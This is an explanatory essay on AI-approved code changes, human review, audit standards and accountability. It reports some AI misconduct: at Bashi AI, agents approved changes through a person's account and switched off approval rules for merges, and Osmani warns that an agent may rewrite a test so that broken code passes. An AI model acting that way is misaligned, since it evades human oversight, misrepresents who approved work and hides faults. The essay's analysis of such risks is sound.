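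The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author. If only the author has looked at a change, it has had no human code review in the usual sense. The team tracks how often it reverts changes and how often they cause incidents, to check that it is saving people's time and not just creating repairs for later.

From June to September, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share the team reverted fell by more than 40%. If the number had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, the team would still have reverted about 20% more changes in total. The falling share is a good sign for the process as a whole, but it doesn't show that dropping human approval did no harm, because the team had also added other checks and Claude may have been writing better code by September.

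The process has had problems too. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of AI review overnight. The reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change.

Anthropic describes people's role differently elsewhere. Clinton writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that engineers own the final approval of changes across the company. In a training course, Anthropic tells other companies to require a code owner's approval. An engineer can own a decision without reading every line, but it is hard to see how engineers own the final approval of a change that no person has to approve.

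### What Claude Ship can do unaided

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Ship, which gives customers many of the same tools. *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes its three agents. Code Review reports problems, as before. PR Steward fixes them, deals with failed tests and resolves conflicts with other people's changes, but it cannot approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals can approve a change if the customer's policy allows it.

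A programmer can start most of this with one command, `/ship`. Claude then commits the waiting changes, opens a pull request, reviews it and fixes the problems it judges to be real. It watches the pull request for up to seven days and responds to comments and failed tests. Osmani (2026) notes in *A practical guide to shipping with Claude Code* that Claude won't commit files that appear to contain passwords or files that set rules for Claude, so a person has to commit those.

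Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* explains how a company writes its policy. A rule for the shop might look like this:

```
- purpose: "Payment changes take two people."
  paths: ["payments.py"]
  verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
```

`seats: 2` means two people must approve, and `claude: comments` means Claude can't approve. The author can fill one of the seats, so Ana and Ben would be enough. If several rules cover a change, the strictest one applies. A rule can also depend on facts such as the number of changed lines, or on a model's answer to a question such as how risky the change is.

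Anthropic warns that these settings can let a change through without human review, perhaps unexpectedly. With one seat, Ana can approve her own change without anyone else having to review it. With no seats, an agent's change can merge before any person has seen it. If GitHub requires one approval, Claude's may meet that requirement.

A company can remove the AI review by accident. Allowing Claude to approve a change does not start a Code Review, so Claude can approve a change that nothing has reviewed unless the company adds a rule that Code Review must pass first. A company that only wanted to replace its human reviewers could end up with nothing checking its code because of a careless policy file, which would match the more extreme reading of Musk's prediction.

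For this reason, Anthropic recommends that most customers start in "observe" mode, in which Claude reports the decision the policy would produce, but that decision doesn't take effect. A company can compare these decisions with what its reviewers do before it relies on the policy.

Mawer (2026), in *Claude Approvals*, likes the idea but objects to the more permissive starter policy because it leaves the files that steer a company's agents unguarded. If someone at the shop changed Claude's instructions so that it ignored rounding errors in prices, the one-line change might look harmless, but it would affect every later review. Mawer argues that an AI classifier should be able to add human reviewers to a change but never remove them. That would be safer but save less time, because every change would still need as many human reviewers as the fixed rules require.

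Anthropic's example of Claude Ship is a small documentation fix. A customer had misunderstood a page, and a product manager asked Claude whether anyone was fixing it. Claude opened a pull request with a correction. Code Review found nothing serious, a documentation reviewer signed off, Claude Approvals passed the change, and the new text went out that evening.

### Teams that have mostly stopped reviewing

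Some companies have published results from letting AI approve many of their changes. Vercel, which hosts websites, used to require a person's approval for every change to one of its largest repositories. The repository holds its marketing site, documentation, sign-up pages and customer dashboards, and receives more than 400 pull requests a week. Phamous, Taylor and Dodds (2026) report in *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* that by April 2026 an agent was reviewing and merging 58% of those pull requests without a human reviewer.

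Vercel's average time to merge fell from 29 hours to 10.9, probably mostly because many changes no longer waited for a reviewer. If 58% of changes had merged instantly and the rest had still taken 29 hours, the average would have been about 12 hours. This estimate assumes that both groups used to take equally long, which may not be true, but it suggests that people did not get much faster at reviewing the changes that still reached them.

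At the messaging company Customer.io, the time to merge fell from 3.5 hours to 33 minutes. Bates also reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that the first 500 AI-approved changes caused no incidents for customers. This is encouraging, but 500 changes are too few to rule out rare incidents. If one change in 167 caused an incident, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 500. At that rate, a team that merged 60 such changes a week would have an incident roughly every three weeks.

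The backup company Rewind replaces the general human reviewer with several specialised AI reviewers. Its *Review is the bottleneck now* describes reviewers for subjects including database changes, outside software and the correctness of backups. Each assesses how a fault in the change would affect users, and Rewind forbids them from commenting on matters such as naming. This keeps the comments relevant but loses some of the improvements to working code that human reviewers often suggest.

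In a few teams, people have almost stopped reviewing individual changes. One team reports merging 769 pull requests this way in a month. The AI reviewer and the agent that wrote the code went back and forth nearly 11 times per change on average, and half the changes merged within about 31 minutes. People on the team read the outcomes and adjust the reviewer's instructions. The team says this has not harmed quality, but its figures measure speed rather than faults.

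The programmer paddo also has no human reviewer for most projects, and adds a model from a different AI company as a reviewer. Over five weeks in the autumn, paddo's logs contain 51 cases in which another model reviewed a change after Claude. In 29 of them, the other model found a serious bug that Claude confirmed when asked to check. One of these bugs made the program count a refund twice after a payment service timed out. About a quarter of the other models' findings were wrong.

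These numbers are rough, as paddo admits. All the serious bugs came from about ten changes, and one pull request accounted for 12 of the 29 cases. Some of the bugs entered the code between the two reviews, so Claude had not missed them. Even so, the logs give a team without human reviewers a reason to try a second model before trusting the first one's approval.

### How far has the practice spread?

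These examples come from companies that chose to write about their success, and several of those companies sell AI tools. Data from public projects are broader, but they mostly show who comments on changes, not who approves them.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied 39,122 review comments on pull requests written by coding agents. AI agents wrote 72% of the comments. Of the 33,596 pull requests, 61% received no review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%.

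Part of the reason is the kind of project. Many of the agents' pull requests were in projects that may have reviewed little of anything. Duma and colleagues therefore also looked at projects that had both agent-written and human-written pull requests. Their counts give these shares:

| Who reviewed the pull request | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 29% | 35% |
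| Only AI | 41% | 35% |
| Only people | 6% | 17% |
| Both | 24% | 14% |

In these projects, people took part in reviewing about 30% of agents' pull requests and 31% of other people's. AI comments made up a large share because AI reviewers added many to both kinds of pull request, not because people avoided agents' work in particular.

In these projects, 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on pull requests written by people. The remaining comments include real criticism but also remarks such as "thanks" and "done", so counting them all would overstate how much checking took place.

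The study provides little evidence about automatic approval. A person may still have had to merge a pull request that had only AI comments, and may have carefully read one with no recorded review before merging it. The data come from AIDev, a collection first released in 2025, before Copilot or Claude Approvals could approve changes.

Google DeepMind gave a more recent figure in October 2026, when it said that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. This measures how often people help make changes, rather than how often they review them. If Ana tells an agent to add a cancellation function and Copilot approves the result, the change counts toward the 88% because Ana steered it, even though no second person has checked it. If an agent updates a library entirely by itself and Ben then reads every line, the change falls in the other 12%.

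## Who answers for a change that no person has read?

Responsibility usually falls on the person who submitted the change or whoever decided that software could approve it. The main security standards don't require a second person to read new code, but companies under audit have to show who approved each change. That is hard when AI agents work through people's accounts.

### Why nobody should do it alone

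Many companies split sensitive jobs so that nobody can complete one alone. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also pay it. Auditors call this separation of duties. In software, it means nobody can write a change and put it into use without someone else's agreement. Companies usually enforce this by requiring an approval before a merge.

At Ana's shop, the rule gives Ben a chance to notice an honest mistake and makes fraud harder. If Ana could release code alone, she could add a line that sends a few pence from every order to her own bank account. With the rule, she needs Ben to overlook the line or join in. The rule also hinders a thief who steals Ana's password, because the thief needs a second account to release code.

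A second AI meets only some of these needs. It can catch honest mistakes, though it may share the author's blind spots if the same model wrote the code. Its protection against fraud depends on who controls it. If Ana can rewrite its instructions, she still controls both the code and its review. If another team runs it and Ana can't change its settings, it is an obstacle to her and to the thief, and it may read more of the diff than a hurried colleague would. But Ben, unlike the AI, could lose his job or face prosecution if he helped Ana steal, which gives him a reason to refuse.

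Some rules explicitly require approval by people. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) cites a draft of SLSA, a framework for protecting software against tampering, under which two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch. Under a related GitHub rule, a person who asks GitHub's own coding agent for a change cannot give the required approval. Without that rule, Ana could have the agent write her fraudulent line and then approve it as though she were a second person.

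### What the standards require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used set of practices for writing secure software. Practice PW.7 of the latest draft, *Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF) Version 1.2* (Booth, Ogata and colleagues, 2025), lets each organisation choose whether to check its code by code review (a person looks directly at the code), code analysis (tools look for problems), or both. The tools may work "in a fully automated way", so the practice does not require a human reviewer.

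One of the draft's examples suggests that programmers check their own code, but only in addition to a check by "other people or tools". The framework therefore favours a second check, but a tool can do it instead of another person. The framework is also voluntary for private companies.

The draft revises version 1.1, from February 2022, and NIST accepted comments on the draft until 30 January 2026. It adds a practice on continual improvement and another on safe updates. The second includes releasing updates in stages and being able to undo a bad one, much as the Claude Code team does. PW.7 covers only code that people can read, so it would no longer apply to most new programs if AI wrote binaries directly, as Musk predicted in February.

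Companies that handle card payments must follow stricter rules. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, requires them to review custom software for security holes before release and fix any they find. This applies to software on systems that hold card data or connect to those that do. The review can be manual, automated or both.

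If people do the review, the standard adds two conditions. The reviewer must know secure programming and be someone other than the author, and management must approve the change before release. The manager can be anyone with formal responsibility for releases who neither wrote nor reviewed the code, so a manual review normally takes three people. Neither condition applies to an automated review, so a company that replaced Ben with software would need fewer people to meet this part of the standard. Its writers probably didn't intend that. They may well have been thinking of static analysis tools, but their wording also allows AI reviewers.

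Other parts of PCI DSS still require documented approval from authorised parties for changes to live systems. Companies must also separate the roles of staff who work on test systems from those of staff who work on live ones. Together, these rules imply that somebody is responsible for each release, even if nobody has read the code.

The current version of PCI DSS, 4.0.1, came out in June 2024, and the PCI Security Standards Council said it neither added nor removed requirements. Some requirements that had been optional became compulsory on 31 March 2025. The council asked for comments on the standard again between 3 June and 20 July 2026, according to Bright Defense's *PCI DSS v4.0.1 Sets New Baseline For Cardholder Data Security*, so the council's position on automated review could change.

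Safety standards require more independence. DO-178C, which aviation regulators accept for aircraft software, ranks programs by how much harm a failure could do. At the most critical levels, someone other than the developer must check that the source code meets its detailed requirements. A tool can take over this check from a human reviewer, but the company normally has to show first that the tool is reliable enough. That would probably be difficult with today's AI reviewers because they can give different answers about the same code.

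### Amazon's outages and the second reviewer

A company can demand more review than any standard does, and Amazon reportedly did so after its shopping site had four serious incidents in one week in March 2026. In the worst, on 5 March, customers could not check out or see prices or account details for about six hours. Amazon blamed a faulty "software code deployment", according to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*.

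The Financial Times and Amazon disagree about AI's part in the outages. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the reporting. An early version of an Amazon staff briefing note for a meeting on 10 March listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Somebody deleted the reference before the meeting. The Financial Times saw both versions, and it also quotes a line from the note about new uses of generative AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established".

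Amazon says that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated page on an internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems, which let one team's mistake spread further than it should have. It also says that the Financial Times has corrected some of its first claims.

Both accounts could be largely true. An engineer who asks an AI for advice and then makes the change personally has arguably made an "AI-assisted change" without using any AI-written code. The note also described a pattern over several months, while Amazon's statement concerns a few outages in one week. The published evidence does not show that AI-written code brought down the site, although some coverage suggested it did.

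The reports about new review rules conflict as well. Fortune relayed the Financial Times' claim that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon said reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. But NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reported a 90-day "code safety reset" in which engineers had to document changes to 335 critical systems and get two reviews before deploying them.

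These claims are compatible if the two-review rule applied to every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. CNBC's reporting suggests that it did. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the site.

Amazon has confirmed that it took a similar step after a separate incident in December 2025, when its cloud business, AWS, had an interruption that news reports linked to the company's AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon attributed the interruption to misconfigured access controls, which it said could happen with any tool, and added "mandatory peer review for production access". Engineers would need a colleague's approval before working on live systems.

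A second reviewer might not have prevented the wiki incident. A person had already accepted the AI's advice. Another engineer would have helped only by knowing that the page was out of date, and an AI reviewer that read the same page could have made the same mistake. Still, Amazon's managers reportedly turned to human review in the emergency, adding it to the company's most important systems around the time Musk predicted the end of code review. Amazon was then planning to spend $200 billion in a year, much of it on AI. The reset was due to last only 90 days, and neither Amazon nor the news reports say whether it reduced outages.

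### When an approval may not be a person's

An approval rule separates duties only if the two accounts belong to two people who make their own decisions. This was no longer certain at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software helps credit funds analyse borrowers' finances. Manji, its technical lead, ran many coding agents at once, mostly through Manji's GitHub account. Some agents reviewed colleagues' changes and submitted approvals.

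Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which many business customers ask for before trusting a supplier with confidential data. Under SOC 2, a company should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but it need not have two people review them. Bashi AI had chosen to use approvals by someone other than the author as evidence of this control, so Manji examined the company's records to see how good that evidence was.

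From 3 to 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 changes into its main branch, not counting routine updates by a bot. Each had passed its required tests and had an approval from an account other than the author's. But for 71 of them, or 27%, an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. GitHub recorded each of these as an ordinary approval by Manji.

For some of those 71 changes, the agent was passing on Manji's decision, and for others Manji had left the decision to the agent. Manji kept no record of which were which, and GitHub's records could not show it either. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried signs that an agent had helped write them. For some of these, an agent may have both written the code and decided to accept it, although the record showed two people. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product.

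The other 192 approvals came from two engineers' accounts, but that does not guarantee that a person read the code. One of the engineers told Manji that agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review. The engineer then checked the agents' findings and decided what to post. The engineer made a real decision, but a person who checks only the agents' findings will not notice problems the agents missed.

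The record of an approval can omit the reviewer's conditions. The same engineer approved two changes on the condition that someone fix a misleading figure. GitHub has no conditional approval, so it recorded ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. Manji concludes that reviewers should put conditions in a formal request for changes, and that a team should agree on what an approval means.

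Manji's main remedy is to give agents their own accounts and count only people's approvals towards the requirement. An agent could still comment on a change, but a required approval would always be traceable to a person. Only people should be able to change the approval rules, too. Before October, agents had used Manji's account to switch the rules off for particular merges. PCI DSS similarly bars staff from sharing security tokens and smart cards, because sharing can make it impossible to tell who used them.

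Separate accounts would show who took responsibility, but not how carefully that person looked. Bashi AI planned to introduce them before the audit but had not yet done so three days after the study ended. The study covers only one company with three engineers, and no auditor has assessed its evidence. Still, the study is more believable than most of what companies say about themselves, because Manji was reporting a weakness in Manji's own approvals.

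### Whom reviewers hold responsible

Reviewers tend to expect the person who submitted a change to answer for it. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 people in 31 countries who had experience of code review for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* About 78% had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

Few respondents rejected AI-written code on principle, but many wanted a person to take responsibility for it. Before starting a detailed review of an AI-written change, 42% looked for evidence that a known person would maintain the code, and 32% looked for an explicit statement of ownership. One respondent asks submitters "to confirm they understand the change and will maintain it". Another said that at their workplace, a person ultimately submits every change and is responsible for it, whether or not AI wrote it.

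Even when a change passed its tests, somebody still needed to explain it. The researchers asked respondents how likely they were to accept a change without asking for further explanation if it had passed its automated tests. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely" for some of the kinds of change in the survey.

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
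| Low-risk clean-up | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| New tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Restructuring that should not alter what the program does | 52% | 20% |
| Performance improvement | 23% | 12% |
| Login or security code | 8% | 5% |

The gap is widest for restructuring. Tests can rarely prove that a program behaves exactly as before, so a reviewer has to rely partly on the author's assurance. With AI-written code, there may be no person who can give a reliable one. The true effect of AI authorship is probably smaller than these gaps suggest, because the question about AI came second and asked specifically about explanations from a person.

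The respondents' preferences partly match the companies' rules for automatic approval. They were most willing to accept clean-ups, documentation and tests, which are among the changes Meta lets software approve. But even for documentation, a third were not inclined to accept AI's work without an explanation.

Many also described responsibility as part of a fair exchange, in which the submitter makes a change easy to review and the reviewer gives it proper attention. Rahman and colleagues use the term "reviewability debt" for the work that falls on reviewers when a change looks finished but nobody has explained it, tested its assumptions or agreed to look after it. One respondent complained of submitters who save themselves ten minutes and take up an hour of the reviewer's time. In 61% of the 128 usable answers about unequal effort, respondents said in some form that AI use was acceptable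 if the submitter understood the change and would answer for it.

Some open-source projects have begun to write down such expectations. Rahman and colleagues cite a study by Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

On this view, automatic approval doesn't change who is responsible. If Copilot approved Ana's faulty refund function, Ana would still answer for it, because she submitted it. The principle is harder to apply when an agent starts work by itself, for instance in response to an alarm at night. Then nobody has really submitted the change, and the nearest equivalent to a submitter is the person who set up the agent.

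The survey also covered only reviewers, who have an obvious interest in making submitters responsible. Submitters might say that a reviewer who approves a change shares the blame for it. And people who feel strongly about AI-written code may have been more likely to answer.

### The case against requiring a person's approval

A required human approval may add little except a name. People often approve changes without comment, as they did at the company with the doubling target. The engineer at Bashi AI who worked with review agents said the effort of re-approving an unchanged diff after a routine update was "close to zero". The PCI standard's guidance describes code review as "a tiring process" and recommends giving reviewers small amounts of code and monitoring their workload. If a company ignores that advice and sends Ben 60 changes a week, his approval may mislead an auditor more than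 a note that only software had checked the code.

Automatic checks can also leave fuller records. For each test run, GitHub stores the exact version of the code, the start and finish times and the result. For an approval, it stores the account, the version and the time, but nothing about what the reviewer read. Busy reviewers are also more likely than software to skip a step. Before Bashi AI enforced its approval rule, 379 of 391 merges came after the required tests had passed, but only 127 had an approval from someone other than the author. Administrators could merge without an approval at that time, and they usually did.

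Automatic records can be wrong too. On 1 October a script at Bashi AI recorded that four changes had passed their tests before the merge. Three had failed, and the fourth's tests had not started. The script had read a general status instead of the result of the required test. Even a correct record does not prove that the code works, because faulty code can pass its tests, as Ana's refund function did.

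Even if Ben approves changes without reading them, requiring his approval gives some protection against a stolen password, because the thief still needs Ben to act. That protection disappears if an agent uses Ben's account to approve any change that passes the tests.

A company could also make someone responsible for the approval process instead of each change. PCI DSS already does something similar for manual reviews, where the manager who approves a release confirms that the review took place but doesn't have to repeat it. The head of the shop's payments team could decide which changes an AI may approve, check a sample of them and answer for the results. In Ronacher's comparison with the textile mills, this person would be closer to the factory owner than to the weaver.

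Someone who answers for automatic approvals without controlling them can only take the blame when a change fails. For the arrangement to work, that person needs to know which changes were approved without anyone reading them, and must be able to tighten the rules or switch the approvals off.

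## Do people still need to read and understand the code?

Even engineers who defend code review mostly accept that people can no longer read every line. They disagree with its critics about whether people should still read the changes that could do serious damage, and whether a team can maintain a program that none of its members understands well. If AI wrote binaries directly, as Musk forecast in February, there would be no source code to read.

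### The case against reading every change

David Loker directs AI at CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer. In *Nobody is going to read the code*, published in May, Loker (2026) predicted that most developers would stop looking at code within 12 months. He doesn't think AI writes good code. When CodeRabbit compared 470 open-source pull requests, logic and correctness problems were 75% more common in the AI-assisted ones. Loker argues that people are bad at finding such faults, especially in very large diffs. He wants machines to read the code and people to check whether the program does what they asked for.

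The same figures could support the opposite advice. If AI makes more mistakes in logic, dropping a check makes sense only if another check catches at least as much. Someone checking the result can also easily miss a mistake. When Ana's cancellation function refunded 50p on a £50 order, the order showed as cancelled and a refund went out, so she would have had to look at the amount to notice the mistake. Loker's deadline is May 2027. Halfway to that date, most respondents to the LeadDev survey sponsored by his own company said developers still reviewed AI-generated code by hand.

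The Claude Code team, whose employer also sells AI review, has a more careful argument. In Wang's October account, whether a person read the code is "an imprecise proxy" for what the team wants to know, which is what could go wrong with a change and which check would catch it. A person reading a diff may not realise that a page will take ten seconds to load once the shop has 50,000 products, but a timed test would show it. The number of changes matters too. Changes to Anthropic's main repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. At one minute per change, reading one day's changes would take 500 hours.

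To choose the right check, though, a team has to know what could go wrong. Nobody at the shop had thought about vouchers when Ana corrected the delivery rule, and Ben thought of them because he was reading her change. Without readers, a team depends more on what it already knows could go wrong. The Claude Code team turns every incident into a test for its AI reviewer, as paddo notes with approval, but that helps only after something has gone wrong.

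Simon Willison (2026), who co-created the web framework Django and does not work for a company that sells AI review, wrote in August that looking over each line had never been the best way to check a change. He thinks the key skill is giving an agent clear instructions and then confirming that it followed them, which sometimes means reading all the code. In March, he told programmers not to file pull requests containing code they hadn't reviewed themselves. The two statements are compatible if reviewing code can include running it.

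One trial order for exactly £50 would have exposed Ana's original delivery fault faster than reading the code. But somebody has to think of trying £50, and seeing `> 50` in the code makes that easy.

### What one team's reviewers missed

In *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, Cate (2026) measured how much one open-source team's reviews caught. Cate, a former engineering manager, had Claude study 4,176 comments by twelve reviewers and turn their recurring complaints into 57 checks. Claude then applied the checks to about 500 recently merged pull requests, using the version the first reviewer saw. It found about 700 problems, and nobody had raised 71% of them.

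| Kind of problem | People or AI reviewers raised | People raised |
|---|---|---|
| Needs judgement, such as how parts of a program run at the same time | 75% | 43% |
| Style | 32% | 22% |
| Missing tests | 14% | 9% |
| Mechanical mistakes that a simple automatic check could find | 10% | 5% |

Most of the missed problems did not seem to matter. Claude could trace 345 of them through later changes to the code, and in 20 cases a bug fix or reversal changed the same lines. Judging by other new code in the same pull requests, Cate would have expected about 17. The difference could easily be chance, but with numbers this small, the true rate could also be nearly twice the expected one.

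The follow-up lasted between two and 42 days and could not detect code that works but makes the next change harder. It also covered only the problems that reviewers missed, so it can't show what would have happened if the problems they did raise had gone unmentioned. The share of judgement problems that reviewers raised is probably overstated, because Claude could see their comments while looking for problems.

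The audit supports Willison on mechanical mistakes, which people rarely caught and software can check for every time. It supports Loker less strongly, because people did much better on problems that needed judgement.

### What people learn from each other's changes

The Claude Code team gives code review two jobs, catching faults and building a shared understanding of the program. Ronacher (2026), in *The Tower Keeps Rising*, argues that large projects depend on this understanding, which covers what the program's concepts mean, who owns which part and why the program is built the way it is. Little of it is in any one document. People used to pick it up because they could hardly change a colleague's code without reading it and asking questions, which agents now let them skip. Reading and asking questions slowed the work, and Ronacher accepts that much of this slowness was waste, but says that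 some of it "synchronizes people".

Suppose Ana asks an agent to add gift cards to the shop, and Ben asks another to add loyalty discounts. One agent takes "order total" to mean the price before any reduction, and the other the price after. Each change passes its tests, and Ana and Ben never have to discuss what the term means. Months later a customer who used both gets the wrong refund, and nobody can say which meaning the shop intended.

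Ronacher compares such projects to the Tower of Babel, whose builders had to stop when they lost their common language. People using agents can carry on building after they lose theirs, so they may not notice the loss.

One answer is that people can ask an AI when they need to understand something. Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes a change from finding the author of a piece of code and asking them about it to asking Claude first. InfoQ reports that the Claude Code team says nobody keeps a complete mental model of how its codebase fits together, and that the team doesn't think anyone needs one. This is less radical than it sounds, since nobody ever had a complete mental model of an operating system either.

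The anonymous blogger claudenews replies in *Claude Code Is Getting Harder to Hold in Your Head* (2026) that a team may get by without a complete mental model most of the time but still need one occasionally. The blogger also asks how the team would know when Claude, which both writes the code and explains it, is confidently wrong. Asking Claude again may not help. When paddo had AI models redo real changes from a working program, Claude Opus failed the same two tests on one change in all four runs, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. This evidence is indirect because the models were writing code, not explaining it.

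Ronacher's argument doesn't require anyone to understand everything, either. Ana and Ben only need to agree on what "order total" means. An AI can tell each of them what the code does now, but if they want it to do different things, they still have to talk to each other.

Edward Yang, who works on PyTorch and writes as ezyang, thinks reaching this kind of agreement should be the main purpose of review within a team. In *Code review as human alignment, in the era of LLMs* (December 2025), he gives the example of code that handles errors that can't happen, which AI often adds. If Yang only wanted that code removed, he could send his comment straight to an AI. He sends it to the author because the author accepted the code, which suggests the two of them disagree about what the program already guarantees. Once they agree, the author can have an AI fix such problems before Yang sees the change.

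On this view, people would have something to discuss even if AI wrote perfect code. But if they first discover a disagreement in a pull request, somebody has already done the work. A team could settle the question earlier in a design meeting or a written rule. Review also doesn't spread agreement dependably. In Cate's audit, only half the reviewers ever raised the architecture rule that came up most often, and in 65 cases a reviewer objected to a problem in one pull request and let the same problem through in another. Still, Cate learned about these disagreements from review comments, which had at least put them on record.

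Reviews also teach junior programmers, who see how colleagues solve problems and find out what is wrong with their own solutions. Yang expects AI to raise the value of juniors who write code poorly but read it well, communicate clearly and have good taste. A commenter on his blog replied that taste comes only from "scar tissues", which people without much experience of code haven't had time to acquire. If so, juniors who neither write much code nor read their colleagues' changes will have trouble developing taste. But Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the database Redis, says in a passage Willison quotes that programmers can learn from AI models as they do from books or colleagues.

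### Does reading less make failures worse?

Christine Lemmer-Webber, who co-wrote the standard behind the social network Mastodon, expects people to stop understanding their code without deciding to. In an August post, Lemmer-Webber (2026) predicted that programmers who promise to review AI-written code responsibly won't be able to keep up, so they will slip and "eventually embrace not knowing".

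Not reading the code might cause problems when a program fails at night and the engineer on duty has never seen the code. The best evidence would compare how long similar teams take to repair failures when they read a lot of their code and when they read little. The available figures on AI adoption and review mostly measure other things.

*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) reports data from Faros AI, which followed 22,000 developers as their teams went from low to high AI use. Incidents per pull request more than tripled, and merges without review rose 31%. Teams with disciplined engineering practices did no better than the rest. These results are what Lemmer-Webber would predict, but they don't show that reading less caused the incidents, because the teams were also producing more code and leaving more of the writing to AI. Osmani also points out that Faros sells products in this market.

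At the company with the doubling target, by contrast, human comments became much rarer and the share of reverted changes did not rise. Neither result measures how long repairs took or how well juniors learned.

Repairs could become slower or faster if people stopped reading the code. An engineer who knows the code may recognise a fault at once. But an agent can search the logs and recent changes faster than a person can, and restoring the previous version requires little understanding of the code. A company could measure the effect by comparing how long it takes to repair failures in code that a colleague had read and in code that nobody had. It would need to compare changes of similar risk, since people tend to read the riskier ones.

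### How much reading does a change need?

Osmani thinks people will no longer read every line of code. In the June essay, he writes that how much they should read depends on how much harm a failure could do, how long the code will last, and how many people need to understand it. In October he co-wrote the Claude Code team's account of its process, which also keeps human review for the riskiest changes.

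The questions give very different answers for a script that renames 300 product photos and for the system that handles the shop's payments.

| Question | Photo script | Payment system |
|---|---|---|
| What happens if it fails? | Some photos get the wrong names | Customers lose money |
| How long will it last? | An afternoon | Perhaps ten years |
| Who has to understand it? | Ana | The payments team and everyone who joins it later |

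Ana can run the script on copies of the photos, check the new names and delete the script without reading it. For a change to payments, Osmani recommends tests, a security check, two different AI reviewers and a person who owns the system. He also advises reading changes to the tests more carefully than changes to the program. An agent that breaks something may rewrite the test to match. For example, a test that expected a £50 refund might now expect 50p and pass.

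The answers can change without anyone noticing. Osmani warns that a project enters a dangerous stage when it gets its first users, because its programmers often keep the habits they had when nobody depended on it. The answers can also conflict. A script that tidies the shop's live order records may exist for only an afternoon and concern only Ana, but it could delete every order. The possible harm should matter most in that case, so somebody should read the script or at least try it on a copy of the records first.

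At the other extreme, Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who works alone, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reading code. Chen writes detailed plans, lets 20 to 30 agents work from them for hours, and runs an automatic check before each merge. Osmani thinks this is reasonable for someone with no large team and no old system to maintain. Chen still puts a lot of careful thought into each program, but does so before the agents write the code.

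### If AI writes the binary

If Musk's forecast came true, everyone would move in Chen's direction. The blogger es617, writing about Musk's claim, distinguishes AI-written source code that people review from source code that AI releases without review. People can still read the unreviewed source code after a failure, but if AI writes only the binary, they lose that option too.

Ronacher (2026) observes in *Fast and Hard Code* that agents already let people release programs in languages they have never learned, and that projects increasingly choose difficult languages, such as Rust. These programmers may be unable to check the source code themselves, but they can ask a colleague who knows the language. Few colleagues could help with a binary. Specialists have tools that turn a binary back into something more readable, and an AI could explain the result, but the names that programmers choose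 are usually gone. `order_total` would be just a location in the computer's memory, so someone looking for a confusion between pounds and pence would have very few clues.

People already run compiled binaries without reading them. But as es617 points out, compilers follow defined rules and give the same output for the same input. An AI may produce a different binary each time it gets the same request, so checking one version doesn't verify the next.

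### What tests can establish

A test needs only a program that runs, so it works on a binary. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds of test for checking an agent's work.

An end-to-end test runs the whole program the way a customer would use it. It might place a £50 order, cancel it and check the amount refunded. Such a test would have caught the 50p refund if it had used the card company's trial system instead of a stand-in.

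A property test checks many generated orders against a rule that should always hold, for example that a full refund equals the payment.

A differential test runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares the results. This is useful when an agent rewrites a program that should behave as before, but the test will treat any fault in the old version as correct.

All three show what the program did on the inputs they tried. Suppose a property test for the delivery rule picks order totals at random between 1p and £200. Only one of the 20,000 possible amounts, £50, exposes Ana's original fault, so a thousand random orders have about a 5% chance of including it. The shop could try all 20,000, but trying every input soon becomes impractical as the number of possibilities grows. If a binary contained a secret 64-bit code that unlocked every customer's account, a computer trying a billion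 codes a second could take 585 years to find it. Someone reading the source code might spot the line that checks for it.

Programmers can also check whether their tests catch mistakes. In mutation testing, which Osmani recommends in the June essay, a tool deliberately adds small faults to the program. It might change `>=` back to `>` in the delivery rule. If every test still passes, the tests are too weak, and the shop needs one for an order of exactly £50.

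### What specifications and proofs add

A specification is a precise statement of what a program should do, such as "Delivery is free if the goods cost £50 or more before vouchers." Tests can check the program against it, and Ben could review that sentence without knowing any programming language. But a specification doesn't show that the program follows the rule, and it leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. For an old program, the code itself may be the only complete record of what it does.

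A proof shows that a program meets its specification for every possible input. Let *b* be the price of the goods in pence before vouchers, and *v* the value of any voucher. The shop could ask for a proof that:

for all *b* ≥ 5000 and all *v*, delivery_charge(*b*, *v*) = 0

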